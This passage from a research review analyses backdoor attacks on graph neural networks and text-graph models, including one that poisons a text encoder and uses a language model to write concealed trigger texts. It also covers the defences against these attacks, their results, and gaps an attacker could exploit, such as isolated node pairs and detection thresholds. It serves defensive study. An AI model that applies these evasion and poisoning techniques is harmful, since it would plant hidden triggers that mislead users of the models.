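The only other attack Xue and colleagues tried with one trigger node was UGBA, Dai and colleagues' attack with a similarity penalty. UGBA normally designs the trigger node's features, but the attacker cannot do that here, so Xue and colleagues gave the node a random text from the graph around the victim. The table shows the results with five examples per class.

| Dataset | ASR, UGBA | ASR, DTGBA | Clean accuracy, UGBA | Clean accuracy, DTGBA |
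|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer | 60.23% | 79.11% | 48.84% | 69.40% |
| WikiCS | 70.96% | 77.56% | 27.62% | 68.36% |
| History | 77.72% | 71.99% | 30.74% | 48.86% |

On History, UGBA has the higher ASR, but its clean accuracy is 18 points below the clean model's. On WikiCS, it loses 44 points.

UGBA's ASR on WikiCS may reflect a prompt that favours the target class for every node, like the always-target model in the earlier example. If the trigger had no effect and the prompt sent 71% of all nodes from other classes to the target class, clean accuracy would be about 29%, close to the reported 27.6%. This calculation assumes ten classes of equal size and the clean model's accuracy on the remaining nodes. The same calculation gives 40% for CiteSeer and 18% for History, but the reported accuracies are higher, so the trigger probably does have some effect there.

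Theory predicts this for a trigger that looks like clean data. A random text from the victim's surroundings is hard to distinguish from a genuine neighbour, so the prompt can raise the ASR only by causing clean nodes to be misclassified too. Adding more trigger nodes of the same kind does not help. On CiteSeer, UGBA's ASR is 60.42% with three nodes, almost the same as with one.

The comparison still puts UGBA at a disadvantage, because UGBA can no longer choose features and does not edit the victim's text. Xue and colleagues also do not say whether they lowered λ for UGBA, which might have preserved some clean accuracy. Their figures for UGBA vary, too. With three nodes on Cora and five examples per class, its clean accuracy is 38.3% in the main comparison but 57.5% in the defence tests before any defence is applied.

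### What the edited text contributes

Xue and colleagues removed parts of DTGBA one at a time and tested it on Cora and CiteSeer, with one trigger node and with three. The parts were the reworded text, the trigger nodes and the text pool. Without the pool, trigger texts had to come from the graph around the victim. Every part helped, and the trigger nodes mattered most. The results add ASR and clean accuracy together, so they don't show which of the two each part improves.

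Xue and colleagues measured the effect of rewording more directly in a separate experiment, though they don't state the trigger size. They compared four ways of rewording the victim's text, and three language models, with a version that left the text unchanged. Rewording changed the ASR by −2.5 to +1.7 on Cora and by +1.5 to +4.0 on CiteSeer. They call this a relative improvement, so the figures may be percentages rather than percentage points. Rewording also raised clean accuracy on Cora by 2.4 to 3.8.

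These effects are small, which makes it more plausible that the trigger node accounts for most of the attack's success. Xue and colleagues nevertheless attribute the one-node results to the text trigger, arguing that it makes the prompt's task easier. This may be true for a single node, whose own signal is weaker, but a one-node ASR with the victim's text unchanged would be better evidence than a combined score.

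Rewording can also get a text classified as the target class without a backdoor. Xue and colleagues trained a text classifier on clean data and gave it the reworded texts. It put 20% to 39% of them in the target class on Cora, depending on the method, and 7% to 14% on CiteSeer. They found that DTGBA worked better when this share was higher. A clean GraphCLIP prompt might therefore also misclassify some of the attacked nodes, but they don't report that control.

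The reworded texts look inconspicuous when measured with BERTScore, which compares their words with those of the originals. Average scores ranged from 95 to 98 out of 100, and Xue and colleagues treat anything above 92 to 95 as well preserved. But the score is an average over the whole text, so altering one sentence hardly changes it. For example, if 25 words in a 150-word text score 85 and the rest score 100, the average is 97.5.

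Such a score can miss a change in meaning, as one of their examples shows. The original abstract is about using finite automata to align sequences, and the target class is case-based reasoning. One reworded version turns a sentence about the results into a claim that case-based reasoning can improve the alignments. The text reads naturally but describes research that the paper did not do. Anyone who knows the paper would notice, and a classifier that reacts to the new sentence is arguably not making a mistake. Shen and colleagues found the same problem in rewritten sentences whose correct label had changed.

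A backdoor can consist entirely of text. In *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) add no nodes or edges. Their attacker picks training nodes that are hard for a stand-in model to classify, replaces or extends their texts with generated text, and labels the nodes with the target class. The highest ASR on Cora was 100%. This result shows that the number of trigger nodes is an incomplete measure of what an attacker changed. It does not show that DTGBA's text is equally powerful, because Luo and colleagues optimise their text against a graph model, whereas DTGBA only instructs a language model to reword its text.

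### G2P2 and unfamiliar datasets

DTGBA did even better on G2P2, where one trigger node was almost as effective as three. The table again gives the ASR followed by the clean accuracy, both with five examples per class.

| Dataset | Clean model's accuracy | DTGBA, three nodes | DTGBA, one node | UGBA, one node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 37.80 | 100 / 36.84 | 99.94 / 37.16 | 97.05 / 34.65 |
| CiteSeer | 45.39 | 99.87 / 44.65 | 99.85 / 44.80 | 95.68 / 41.19 |
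| PubMed | 69.60 | 99.68 / 69.45 | 99.91 / 69.61 | 98.43 / 66.51 |

DTGBA's ASR of above 99% on G2P2, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, is the strongest one-node result in this group of experiments. This may be due more to G2P2 than to DTGBA, because UGBA with a random text as its trigger also exceeds 95% ASR on G2P2 and loses only 3 to 4 points of clean accuracy. The same kind of trigger did badly on GraphCLIP, so G2P2 seems to be unusually easy to attack.

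The clean model is also weak on two of the datasets. On Cora it reaches 38% accuracy, while guessing would get about 20% because the tasks have at most five classes. Many of its decisions must be close, so a small change to the input could be enough to alter them. It would help to know how often a clean prompt puts the same attacked nodes in the target class.

Xue and colleagues also tested an attacker who does not know the victim's dataset. The attacker used one graph to build the text pool and train the prompt and the trigger generator, and the victim used the prompt on another graph. With GraphCLIP, the ASR was 89% when the attacker used Cora and the victim used CiteSeer, and 87% when the datasets were swapped. Clean accuracy was 1.2 and 2.5 points below the clean model's, respectively.

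In tests between two graphs of Twitter accounts, where the attacker aimed to pass bots off as humans, the ASR was 97% and 100%. But the clean model classified only 57% and 66% of accounts correctly on these graphs, in a two-class task, so it must already have made many of the errors the attacker wanted. The paper does not give the trigger size for any of the tests across datasets.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

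Xue and colleagues tested DTGBA against two defences. One, Prune, removed edges with a cosine similarity below 0.2. In the other, the user continued to train the prompt on ten clean examples per class that the attacker had not used. They also tested a version, DTGBA++, which adds random noise to the prompt during training and includes copies of the graph with some nodes and edges missing. Each entry gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy. The results for DTGBA++ are for the highest noise level tested on each dataset.

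| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Prune | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | UGBA | 68.89 / 57.50 | 68.19 / 53.00 | 16.15 / 73.10 |
| Cora | DTGBA | 92.88 / 67.99 | 94.48 / 59.85 | 55.72 / 73.68 |
| Cora | DTGBA++ | 98.63 / 69.75 | 98.95 / 66.70 | 72.81 / 74.04 |
| CiteSeer | UGBA | 66.88 / 54.90 | 64.20 / 43.62 | 4.63 / 73.25 |
| CiteSeer | DTGBA | 95.30 / 71.56 | 91.45 / 65.91 | 49.85 / 73.20 |
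| CiteSeer | DTGBA++ | 99.68 / 71.86 | 93.69 / 64.14 | 89.45 / 74.09 |

Prune hardly affects DTGBA's attack success, but on Cora it lowers clean accuracy by 8 points, compared with 3 when nobody has attacked the prompt. Attack success may rise slightly because Prune cuts some of the victim's genuine edges but leaves the trigger's edge in place, so the trigger has fewer neighbours to dilute its influence.

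Fine-tuning works better. It lowers the ASR from 92.9% to 55.7% on Cora and from 95.3% to 49.9% on CiteSeer, and improves clean accuracy. A user with ten clean examples per class could also tune a new prompt on them instead of using the downloaded one. On Cora, this gives an accuracy of 70.8%.

It is unclear why about half of the attacks still succeed after fine-tuning. Part of the backdoor may survive in the prompt. The reworded text and the chosen neighbour might also work on a clean prompt, in which case further fine-tuning would not help. UGBA's much lower rates don't rule out this second explanation, because its trigger text is random. The success of DTGBA++ doesn't rule it out either, because its trigger generator trains against many slightly different prompts and may learn triggers that work on almost any prompt, including clean ones. Testing the trigger with a prompt that was never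 attacked would separate the two explanations.

In Xue and colleagues' figures, the ASR of DTGBA++ after pruning rises with more noise in training, from 92% to 99% on Cora and from 85% to 94% on CiteSeer. Clean accuracy after pruning falls at the highest noise level. Xue and colleagues nevertheless write that more noise slightly weakens DTGBA++ against Prune.

These defence results probably all come from three-node triggers. The paper does not state the trigger size, but the ASRs without a defence, 92.9% on Cora and 95.3% on CiteSeer, are close to the three-node results in the main comparison and far above the one-node results of 84.4% and 79.1%. Neither the main text nor the appendices report a defence test with a one-node trigger. A one-node trigger with a genuine, similar text might well survive Prune. Fine-tuning could be a greater threat to it, because the lower λ meant that the prompt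 was trained less strongly to learn the backdoor.

### A poisoned graph and a tampered text encoder

*Trojaning the Alignment* also combines text with trigger nodes, but its attack, STAG, starts before the victim trains the graph encoder. The attacker poisons a public graph with trigger nodes and a fixed phrase, and also supplies the text encoder, including an added prompt that the attacker controls. The victim then trains a graph model whose design the attacker doesn't know. At test time, the attacker attaches trigger nodes to a victim node and adds the phrase to that node's text.

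The attack needs triggers in both the graph and the text because training pulls each node's graph vector towards the vector of its own text. If only the graph carries a trigger, the clean text pulls the graph vector back, and a trigger in the text alone leaves nothing to move the graph vector, which the model uses for its prediction.

*Trojaning the Alignment* tested this on GraphCLIP and Cora by measuring how many attacked nodes ended up closer to the target class than to their own class. The share was 6% with trigger nodes alone, 5% with the text trigger alone and 97% with both. In DTGBA, by contrast, rewording the text made little difference. One reason may be that DTGBA leaves the encoders frozen, so training cannot move the node's vector back.

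To conceal its trigger nodes, STAG first uses a small network trained to produce features close to the average text vector of the target class. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, then writes five candidate texts in the style of that class that keep some of the victim's keywords, and the attacker uses the one whose vector is closest to the planned features. Since that vector never matches exactly, the network is also trained to tolerate small shifts in the features, so the attack still works with the real text.

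The second measure keeps the number of links per node close to normal. With $G$ for the graph around a victim before the attack and $\hat{G}$ for the same graph with the trigger, the penalty is

$$\big(\text{mean}(\deg \hat{G}) - \text{mean}(\deg G)\big)^2 + \big(\text{var}(\deg \hat{G}) - \text{var}(\deg G)\big)^2$$

where deg stands for the nodes' numbers of links and var for their variance. Suppose the victim's surroundings consist of 10 nodes and 15 edges, an average of 3 links per node. Eight trigger nodes that all link to each other, with one edge to the victim, raise the average to 4.9. One trigger node with a single link only lowers it to 2.9, so a one-node trigger has little need for this penalty.

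### STAG's results

The standard version uses eight trigger nodes per victim and a poisoning rate of 40%. The tests covered four datasets (Cora, CiteSeer, WikiCS and OGB-arxiv) and three victim models. The third model, GraphGPT, feeds graph vectors into a large language model, which writes the answer.

| Victim model | ASR across the four datasets | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
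| GraphCLIP | 92.4–100% | −2.3 to +1.0 |
| GraphGPT | 93.6–100% | −0.1 to +2.1 |
| G2P2 | 100% | −3.4 to −0.1 |

An older attack that uses only trigger nodes averaged an ASR of 42% in the same tests, and one that uses only text averaged 11%.

The trigger texts are fluent. Their average perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 58 on Cora, compared with 53 for clean texts. ONION, a filter that deletes suspicious words, removed none of the trigger words. Degree matching reduced the change in the average number of links from 4.39 to 0.66.

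STAG gives the same text to all eight nodes of a trigger, so a search for duplicate text would find them. A one-node trigger would not have this weakness.

The amount of poisoning is also hard to hide. On Cora, 60% of the nodes are used for training. If the poisoning rate is a share of these training nodes, the attacker poisons about 650 of them and adds about 5,200 trigger nodes to a graph that originally had 2,708 nodes.

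The large number of trigger nodes affects the defence tests. STAG kept an average ASR across the three victim models of at least 95.2% on Cora and 96.6% on OGB-arxiv against Prune, an outlier detector and DOMINANT. The outlier detector removed the 3% of nodes with the highest scores. On Cora, that is fewer than 240 nodes, so even a perfect detector would have left about 95% of the trigger nodes in place. A detector that learns from the graph may also treat trigger nodes as normal because they are in the majority. The test against Prune is more informative, because Prune cut every edge with a similarity below 0.4, however many there were. None of these tests used a one-node trigger.

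*Trojaning the Alignment* tests triggers of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 nodes on Cora and CiteSeer. The ASR rose with trigger size on both datasets, while clean accuracy varied by no more than 5%. This suggests that a single node makes a weaker trigger, and it is better evidence than DTGBA's comparison because the other settings stayed the same. Part of the rise could still come from the amount of poisoning, since going from 1 to 15 nodes per trigger raises the number of nodes added to Cora from about 650 to 9,750. Liu and Li (2025) found in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* that the ASR on Cora levelled off at five nodes, but they tested no trigger smaller than three.

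## Tests against defences

A defence test compares attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy with and without the defence. It measures whether the attack still works after an inspector acts on a similarity or outlier score, and how much accuracy the inspector gives up by doing so. The score alone only describes how unusual a trigger looks.

Prune and outlier removal are both based on a node's features and links. Newer defences also measure how predictions change when parts of the graph are removed. The main experiments for these newer defences use three-node triggers, so some of what follows about single trigger nodes is inference.

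### Random edge dropping

A working trigger changes the prediction for its victim, so cutting the link between them should change the prediction back. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, built a defence called RIGBD on this idea:

1. The defender trains a GCN on the poisoned graph. Its layers mix only the neighbours' vectors and leave out the node's own.
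2. The defender deletes each edge with probability β, recomputes all predictions, restores the edges and repeats this K times. The standard settings are β = 0.5 and K = 20.
3. Each labelled node gets the score $s(i) = \sum_k \text{KL}(p_i, p_i^k)$. Here $p_i$ holds the node's class probabilities with all edges in place, $p_i^k$ holds those in run $k$, and KL measures how much the two differ.
4. The defender takes the label of the highest-scoring node as the target class, then goes down the ranking until two nodes in a row have other labels. The target-class nodes above that point are the suspects.
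5. A new model trains normally on the other labelled nodes, while an extra term in the loss lowers the suspects' probability of belonging to the target class. This last part is a form of unlearning.

If the node's own vector were included, its weight would grow whenever neighbours disappeared, and the predictions for clean nodes would swing too. With the vector left out, clean nodes on Cora with one to three links had average scores of 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 12.7 for poisoned nodes.

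A one-node trigger with one link should be the easiest for the defence to detect. If the defence drops the link with probability β in each of K runs, it does so Kβ times on average. With β = 0.5 and K = 20, that is 10 times, and the chance that the link survives every run is about one in a million. With β = 0.1 and K = 2, the chance that the link is dropped at least once is only 19%. In a test on OGB-arxiv with these weaker settings and three-node triggers, the defence found 17% of the poisoned nodes, close to that figure.

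Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested one-node triggers with UGBA, which keeps the trigger similar to its victim. Each pair of numbers gives the ASR and then the clean accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | No defence | RIGBD | Poisoned nodes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 40 | 92.5 / 82.2 | 0.4 / 83.7 | 84% |
| Citeseer | 80 | 95.2 / 74.7 | 0.0 / 73.2 | 99% |
| PubMed | 160 | 92.6 / 84.6 | 0.3 / 84.8 | 94% |
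| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 85.3 / 65.4 | 0.0 / 65.9 | 93% |

A single trigger node that resembles its victim can still be easy to defeat. Against three-node triggers from three attacks on six datasets, the defence RIGBD kept the attack success rate at or below 0.34%. On graphs without an attack, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 points.

These tests don't cover one gap in the defence, which restores a node's edges whenever a run deletes all of them. A poisoned node whose only neighbour is a one-node trigger therefore keeps that link in every run and scores zero. An attacker could create such pairs by registering isolated accounts, although a trigger that the model learned from isolated nodes might be too weak to work on a victim with many neighbours.

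Removing poisoned data can't completely stop some triggers, because they work partly without poisoning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a model without any triggers and then attached triggers from DPGBA, the attack that makes trigger nodes look like genuine ones. The ASR was 35% on Cora and 5% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 14% and 2.5% for random guessing. Unlearning can also stop the part of the attack that doesn't depend on poisoning. When the defence found only 17% of the poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, the ASR was about 80% after removing them, but 1.9% after unlearning on them.

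### The same defence in other hands

Two papers from May 2026 compared RIGBD with their own defences and got much worse results from it. The table shows the ASR that remained on Cora in these tests, all of which used three-node triggers.

| Tested by | Poisoned nodes | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | 40 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* | 40 | 9.7% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
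| *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* | 10 | 57.7% | 92.5% | 75.5% |

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* attributes the high ASR to the smaller number of poisoned nodes. In its tests, UGBA's ASR against RIGBD was 0.4% with 40 poisoned nodes and 92.4% with 10, but the similarity threshold also changed between the two tests, from 0.5 to 0.1. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had already tested RIGBD against DPGBA with 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, and it cut the ASR from 88% to 0.05%, so the number of poisoned nodes can't be the whole explanation.

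*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* also suggests that dense triggers have spare connections, so the signal survives when some edges are removed. That can't apply to a single node with one link. The defence's rule for picking suspect nodes may be a weak point, because one clean node at the top of the ranking is enough to make it identify the wrong target class. This is more likely when there are few poisoned nodes. The one-node results for RIGBD all come from its own paper and use at least 40 poisoned nodes, so they need repeating with fewer.

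The comparison in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* also puts Prune and outlier removal at a disadvantage, because it applies them only during training when both can be used at test time too. In these tests, UGBA still had an ASR of 57% on Cora after outlier removal. In experiments by Zhang, Dai and colleagues, who used outlier removal at both stages, it stopped UGBA completely.

### Influence on the neighbours

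*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* proposes a defence, PRAETORIAN, that combines two scores. The internal score is the test, described earlier, for unusually predictable features. The external score is the average change in the predictions for a node's neighbours when that node's features are blanked out. PRAETORIAN passes the combined scores along the edges to the labelled nodes, cuts the ranking at its largest gap, and ignores any label with fewer than five suspects. It then retrains the model without the suspicious nodes and unlearns their link to the target class.

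The reasoning behind the two scores starts from the total effect of a trigger on its victim. This effect is the sum of what each trigger node does alone and what the nodes do only in combination, so at least one of the two parts must account for half of it. A one-node trigger has no combined effect, and everything has to show up in the external score. For a trigger node whose only neighbour is the victim, the paper proves that a version of the external score is at least

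$$\frac{E^2}{C}$$

where $E$ is the length of the change in the victim's class probabilities and $C$ is the number of classes. If the trigger moves 0.8 of the probability from the true class to the target class on Cora, which has seven classes, $E^2$ is 1.28 and the score is at least 0.18. The proof assumes that the scoring model is the attacked model and that blanking out the node has the same effect as removing it. It also puts no limit on the scores of genuine nodes, so it doesn't guarantee that the trigger node stands out.

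The experiments mostly show that the internal score is poor at finding lone trigger nodes. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* lists GTA and UGBA on PubMed and OGB-arxiv as cases in which only one trigger node per victim is active. In three of the four cases, the internal score alone found less than a fifth of the trigger nodes. The exception is UGBA on OGB-arxiv, where the internal score found 91% and the external score found none. The paper doesn't explain this result.

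Across four attacks and four datasets, PRAETORIAN cut the average attack success rate from 85.0% to 0.55%. Clean accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 69.5% for models trained on unattacked graphs. On unattacked graphs, PRAETORIAN flagged no nodes in Cora or Flickr and about three in OGB-arxiv, whereas outlier removal discards a fixed 3% of every graph.

A test on Cora with DPGBA and 10 poisoned nodes varied the trigger size. Entries are again ASR, then clean accuracy.

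| Trigger size | No defence | PRAETORIAN | Trigger nodes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8 / 83.0 | 0.1 / 83.3 | 88% |
| 2 | 86.2 / 82.7 | 2.0 / 83.1 | 96% |
| 3 | 92.4 / 82.0 | 0.6 / 83.4 | 100% |
| 5 | 97.3 / 79.3 | 0.0 / 80.4 | 100% |

The results without a defence are also useful because Zhang, Dai and colleagues hadn't reported DPGBA with one node. A model trained on the clean graph reaches a clean accuracy of about 83.7%. One trigger node lowers this by about 0.7 points and five lower it by 4.4, but the single node also has the lowest ASR. This pattern follows from Xi and colleagues' explanation of trigger size.

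### One node with honest labels

The hardest test for PRAETORIAN combines a one-node trigger with a clean-label attack, in which the attacker poisons only nodes that already belong to the target class. The model would probably have assigned these nodes to that class without the trigger, so blanking it out changes little and the external score stays low. One-node triggers are already hard to detect with the internal score.

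*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* ran this test on Cora with UGBA, DPGBA, and an attack that aims for both similarity to the victim and a normal appearance.

| Attack | Poisoned nodes | No defence | PRAETORIAN | Trigger nodes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA | 10 | 92.2 / 81.5 | 6.8 / 82.9 | 84% |
| UGBA | 160 | 93.1 / 81.7 | 0.3 / 80.8 | 98% |
| DPGBA | 10 | 53.7 / 82.8 | 18.1 / 83.1 | 26% |
| DPGBA | 160 | 81.2 / 82.5 | 0.0 / 82.4 | 90% |
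| Both aims | 10 | 21.6 / 83.3 | 13.9 / 83.6 | 18% |
| Both aims | 160 | 49.0 / 83.1 | 0.6 / 81.3 | 87% |

The attack with both aims has the best-concealed one-node trigger in these defence tests, and also the weakest. With 10 poisoned nodes, the defence misses 82% of the trigger nodes, but only 22% of the attacks succeed even without the defence. Poisoning 160 nodes raises the attack success rate to 49% and also gives the defence enough examples to find most of the trigger nodes.

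Even the 22% may have little to do with a backdoor. DPGBA's three-node triggers had an ASR of 35% on Zhang, Lin and colleagues' clean model for Cora, and the clean-label tests did not measure the ASR on a clean model. Similarly, when PRAETORIAN only removed the suspicious nodes and retrained the model, the average ASR on Cora was still 62%, although in the main tests it missed at most one or two of the ten poisoned nodes. Adding the unlearning step reduced the ASR to 0.8%. The simplest explanation is that many of these triggers work on a model with very little poisoning, much like Chen and colleagues' attack on a fixed model.

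PRAETORIAN does nothing if fewer than five suspects share a label, so an attack with four poisoned nodes would escape it, though four may be too few to plant a backdoor. Raising this minimum to 11, just above the number of poisoned nodes, left an average ASR of 46% on Cora. The paper does not test either case with a single trigger node.

The other weakness is that the external score is an average. An attacker could cut the trigger node's score to a tenth by linking the node to nine extra nodes whose predictions it doesn't change. But the extra links would also weaken the trigger. In a GCN, its weight for a victim with three original neighbours would fall from 0.32 to 0.13.

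### Homophily with the neighbourhood

*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* returns to features. Its measure is the similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours, much like the homophily score that Chen, Yang and colleagues used for injected nodes. The averages were:

| Nodes | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
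| GTA trigger | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| DPGBA trigger | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| UGBA trigger | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The paper argues that making trigger nodes resemble their victims narrows the gap but generally doesn't close it. A trigger node's neighbours usually include other trigger nodes as well as the victim, so resembling the victim doesn't guarantee that it matches its neighbours as a whole.

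This argument doesn't apply to a one-node trigger with one link. The trigger node's homophily, like Chen, Yang and colleagues' score, is just its similarity to the victim, and the attacker can make that similarity as high as the attack allows.

For larger triggers, the argument is also weaker than it looks. If every neighbour has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to a node, the neighbours' average does too. UGBA's penalty applies to every link of a trigger node, so a trigger that met a threshold of 0.5 would have a homophily of at least 0.5, far above the clean average on Cora. The measured homophily of 0.16 shows that the triggers in this experiment didn't meet that threshold, but it doesn't rule out triggers that would.

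According to a theorem in the paper, effective attacks also lower the victims' homophily. For attacks that add nodes, however, the proof assumes this drop, which need not happen. Suppose, for example, that all feature vectors have length 1 and that the victim's three neighbours each have a similarity of 0.18 to it. Adding a trigger node with a similarity of 0.5 raises the average similarity from 0.18 to 0.26.

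The defence CoGBD trains a network to reconstruct each node's features and those of its neighbourhood, and flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It cuts the edges of suspected trigger nodes and unlearns the labels of suspected victims, with weights that depend on the error. Against GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR (which hides its trigger in existing nodes' features), the highest remaining ASR was 7.3%. Clean accuracy was at most one point below the undefended model's. Stronger unlearning lowered the ASR further but gradually reduced clean accuracy.

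On Cora, the 3% limit allows CoGBD to flag about 69 nodes, while the attacks that add nodes plant 40 victims and 120 trigger nodes. CoGBD must have missed more than half of these 160 nodes, yet the attack success rate was zero. As with RIGBD, unlearning on some of the triggers seems to protect against the rest.

All of CoGBD's tests against added nodes use three-node triggers. The calculations above suggest that a similar-looking single node would be harder for CoGBD to find, but these experiments don't show how much harder.

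### Attacks with no edge to cut

RIGBD fails against SPEAR, which adds no edges. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, SPEAR kept an ASR of 62% on Cora and 90% to 100% on the other three datasets against RIGBD. Randomized smoothing has the same weakness. At test time, it randomly deletes edges from many copies of the graph, runs the model on each copy, and uses the most common prediction.

With one link between trigger and victim, the outcome depends on whether the link survives in most of the copies. If the defender drops 70% of the edges and uses 21 copies, this happens only about 3% of the time. Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured much higher success rates for UGBA's three-node triggers:

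| Edges dropped | Cora | PubMed | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 / 83.4 | 96.4 / 84.6 | 98.8 / 64.0 |
| 70% | 46.9 / 69.6 | 37.7 / 85.3 | 29.7 / 57.3 |
| 80% | 37.6 / 65.2 | 28.2 / 86.4 | 23.1 / 54.8 |

They may have used few copies, or some triggers may have had several links. The effect on clean accuracy is clearer. Dropping 80% of the edges lowers it by 18 points on Cora and 9 on OGB-arxiv, but not at all on PubMed, where the features alone are evidently enough to classify most papers.

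Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, designed an attack with this defence in mind. For node classification, their attack, ABARC, changes the victim's own features and cuts its links to dissimilar neighbours. It keeps three limits:

- The victim's new features must have a cosine similarity of more than 0.5 to the old ones.
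- Every value must stay within the range found in the data.
- Every value must be of the right type, such as a whole number for an atomic number.

Against randomized smoothing, ABARC kept an ASR of at least 99% on Cora, CiteSeer and Flickr, and UGBA kept 73% to 85%. The "over 94%" in the paper's abstract refers to a version of the attack on models that classify whole graphs. Dong and colleagues dropped only 40% of the edges, the most that a clean model tolerated well. A single trigger link survives in 60% of the copies at that setting, so the attack will usually survive a majority vote. UGBA's result therefore reflects a mild setting of the defence, while ABARC adds no link that the defence could remove.

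The three limits also seem hard to meet together on Cora. ABARC changes 30% of the features, which is 430 words, while an average paper contains 18. If all 430 were switched on, the similarity to the original could be at most $\sqrt{18/430}$, or about 0.2. The attack must either have switched words off or used features that weren't 0 or 1.

ABARC adds no trigger node, so its success rates don't measure how well trigger-node attacks work. Its limits would still be a sensible check on trigger nodes. For instance, the range limit would rule out the oversized features that Chen and colleagues may have used on PubMed.

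### Letting both sides adapt

Each new attack or defence beats earlier ones. UGBA gets past Prune, DPGBA gets past outlier removal, RIGBD stopped both attacks in its own tests, SPEAR gets past RIGBD, and CoGBD stops SPEAR. A low ASR against older attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows about it. A high ASR against a fixed defence is also weak evidence for the attack, because the defender could respond by changing a threshold. In a fair test, the attacker optimises against the actual defence, the defender retunes within a stated limit on lost accuracy, and the ASR is measured after both have done so.

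In one experiment in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, the attacker ran the complete PRAETORIAN defence repeatedly and kept the triggers that survived it best. PRAETORIAN still cut the attack success rate on Cora from 98% to zero. The undefended model's clean accuracy was only 72%, so the owner might have rejected it anyway. The first round of detection missed two of the three nodes in each trigger, but the defence then found them through the third. A one-node trigger has no other nodes through which it could be found, but the experiment did not test one.

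These papers do not test RIGBD against the one-node clean-label attack either. RIGBD would probably work poorly against it, because it also identifies poisoned training nodes by changes in their predictions, and the predictions for the nodes this attack poisons may hardly change.

At test time, the defender can do better by removing each of a node's edges in turn and checking whether the prediction changes, similar to the earlier idea of removing each node in turn. If a one-node trigger has a single link to its victim, removing that link restores the victim's original surroundings exactly, so the prediction changes whenever the attack has succeeded. RIGBD, PRAETORIAN and CoGBD do all their detection during training and don't make this check. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* suggests something similar as future work. The check's usefulness depends on how many genuine edges also change a prediction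 when removed, which these papers don't measure for individual test nodes.

An attacker could respond by also linking the trigger to some of the victim's neighbours, as in one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, so that the signal has other routes if the direct link is dropped. With three such neighbours, randomly dropping half the edges would still cut every route, including the direct link, in about 21% of runs ($0.5 \times 0.75^3$).

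### Deployed systems

The four papers cite uses such as medical diagnosis, banking and social networks as motivation, but they test only on benchmark datasets. Their results don't show whether anyone has used a graph backdoor against a deployed system, or how well the defences would work in such a system.

Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using these defences. Ten rounds of edge dropping on OGB-arxiv took 0.09 seconds. PRAETORIAN's scoring took 26 minutes, and a faster version cuts detection to about 5% of the original time. Access to the training data is a bigger problem, since all three training-time defences need the poisoned graph and have to train a new model. They don't directly help someone who has downloaded a backdoored prompt without its training data, as in Xue and colleagues' attack. If the attacker targets a fixed, honestly trained model, the training graph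 contains no poisoned nodes to detect.
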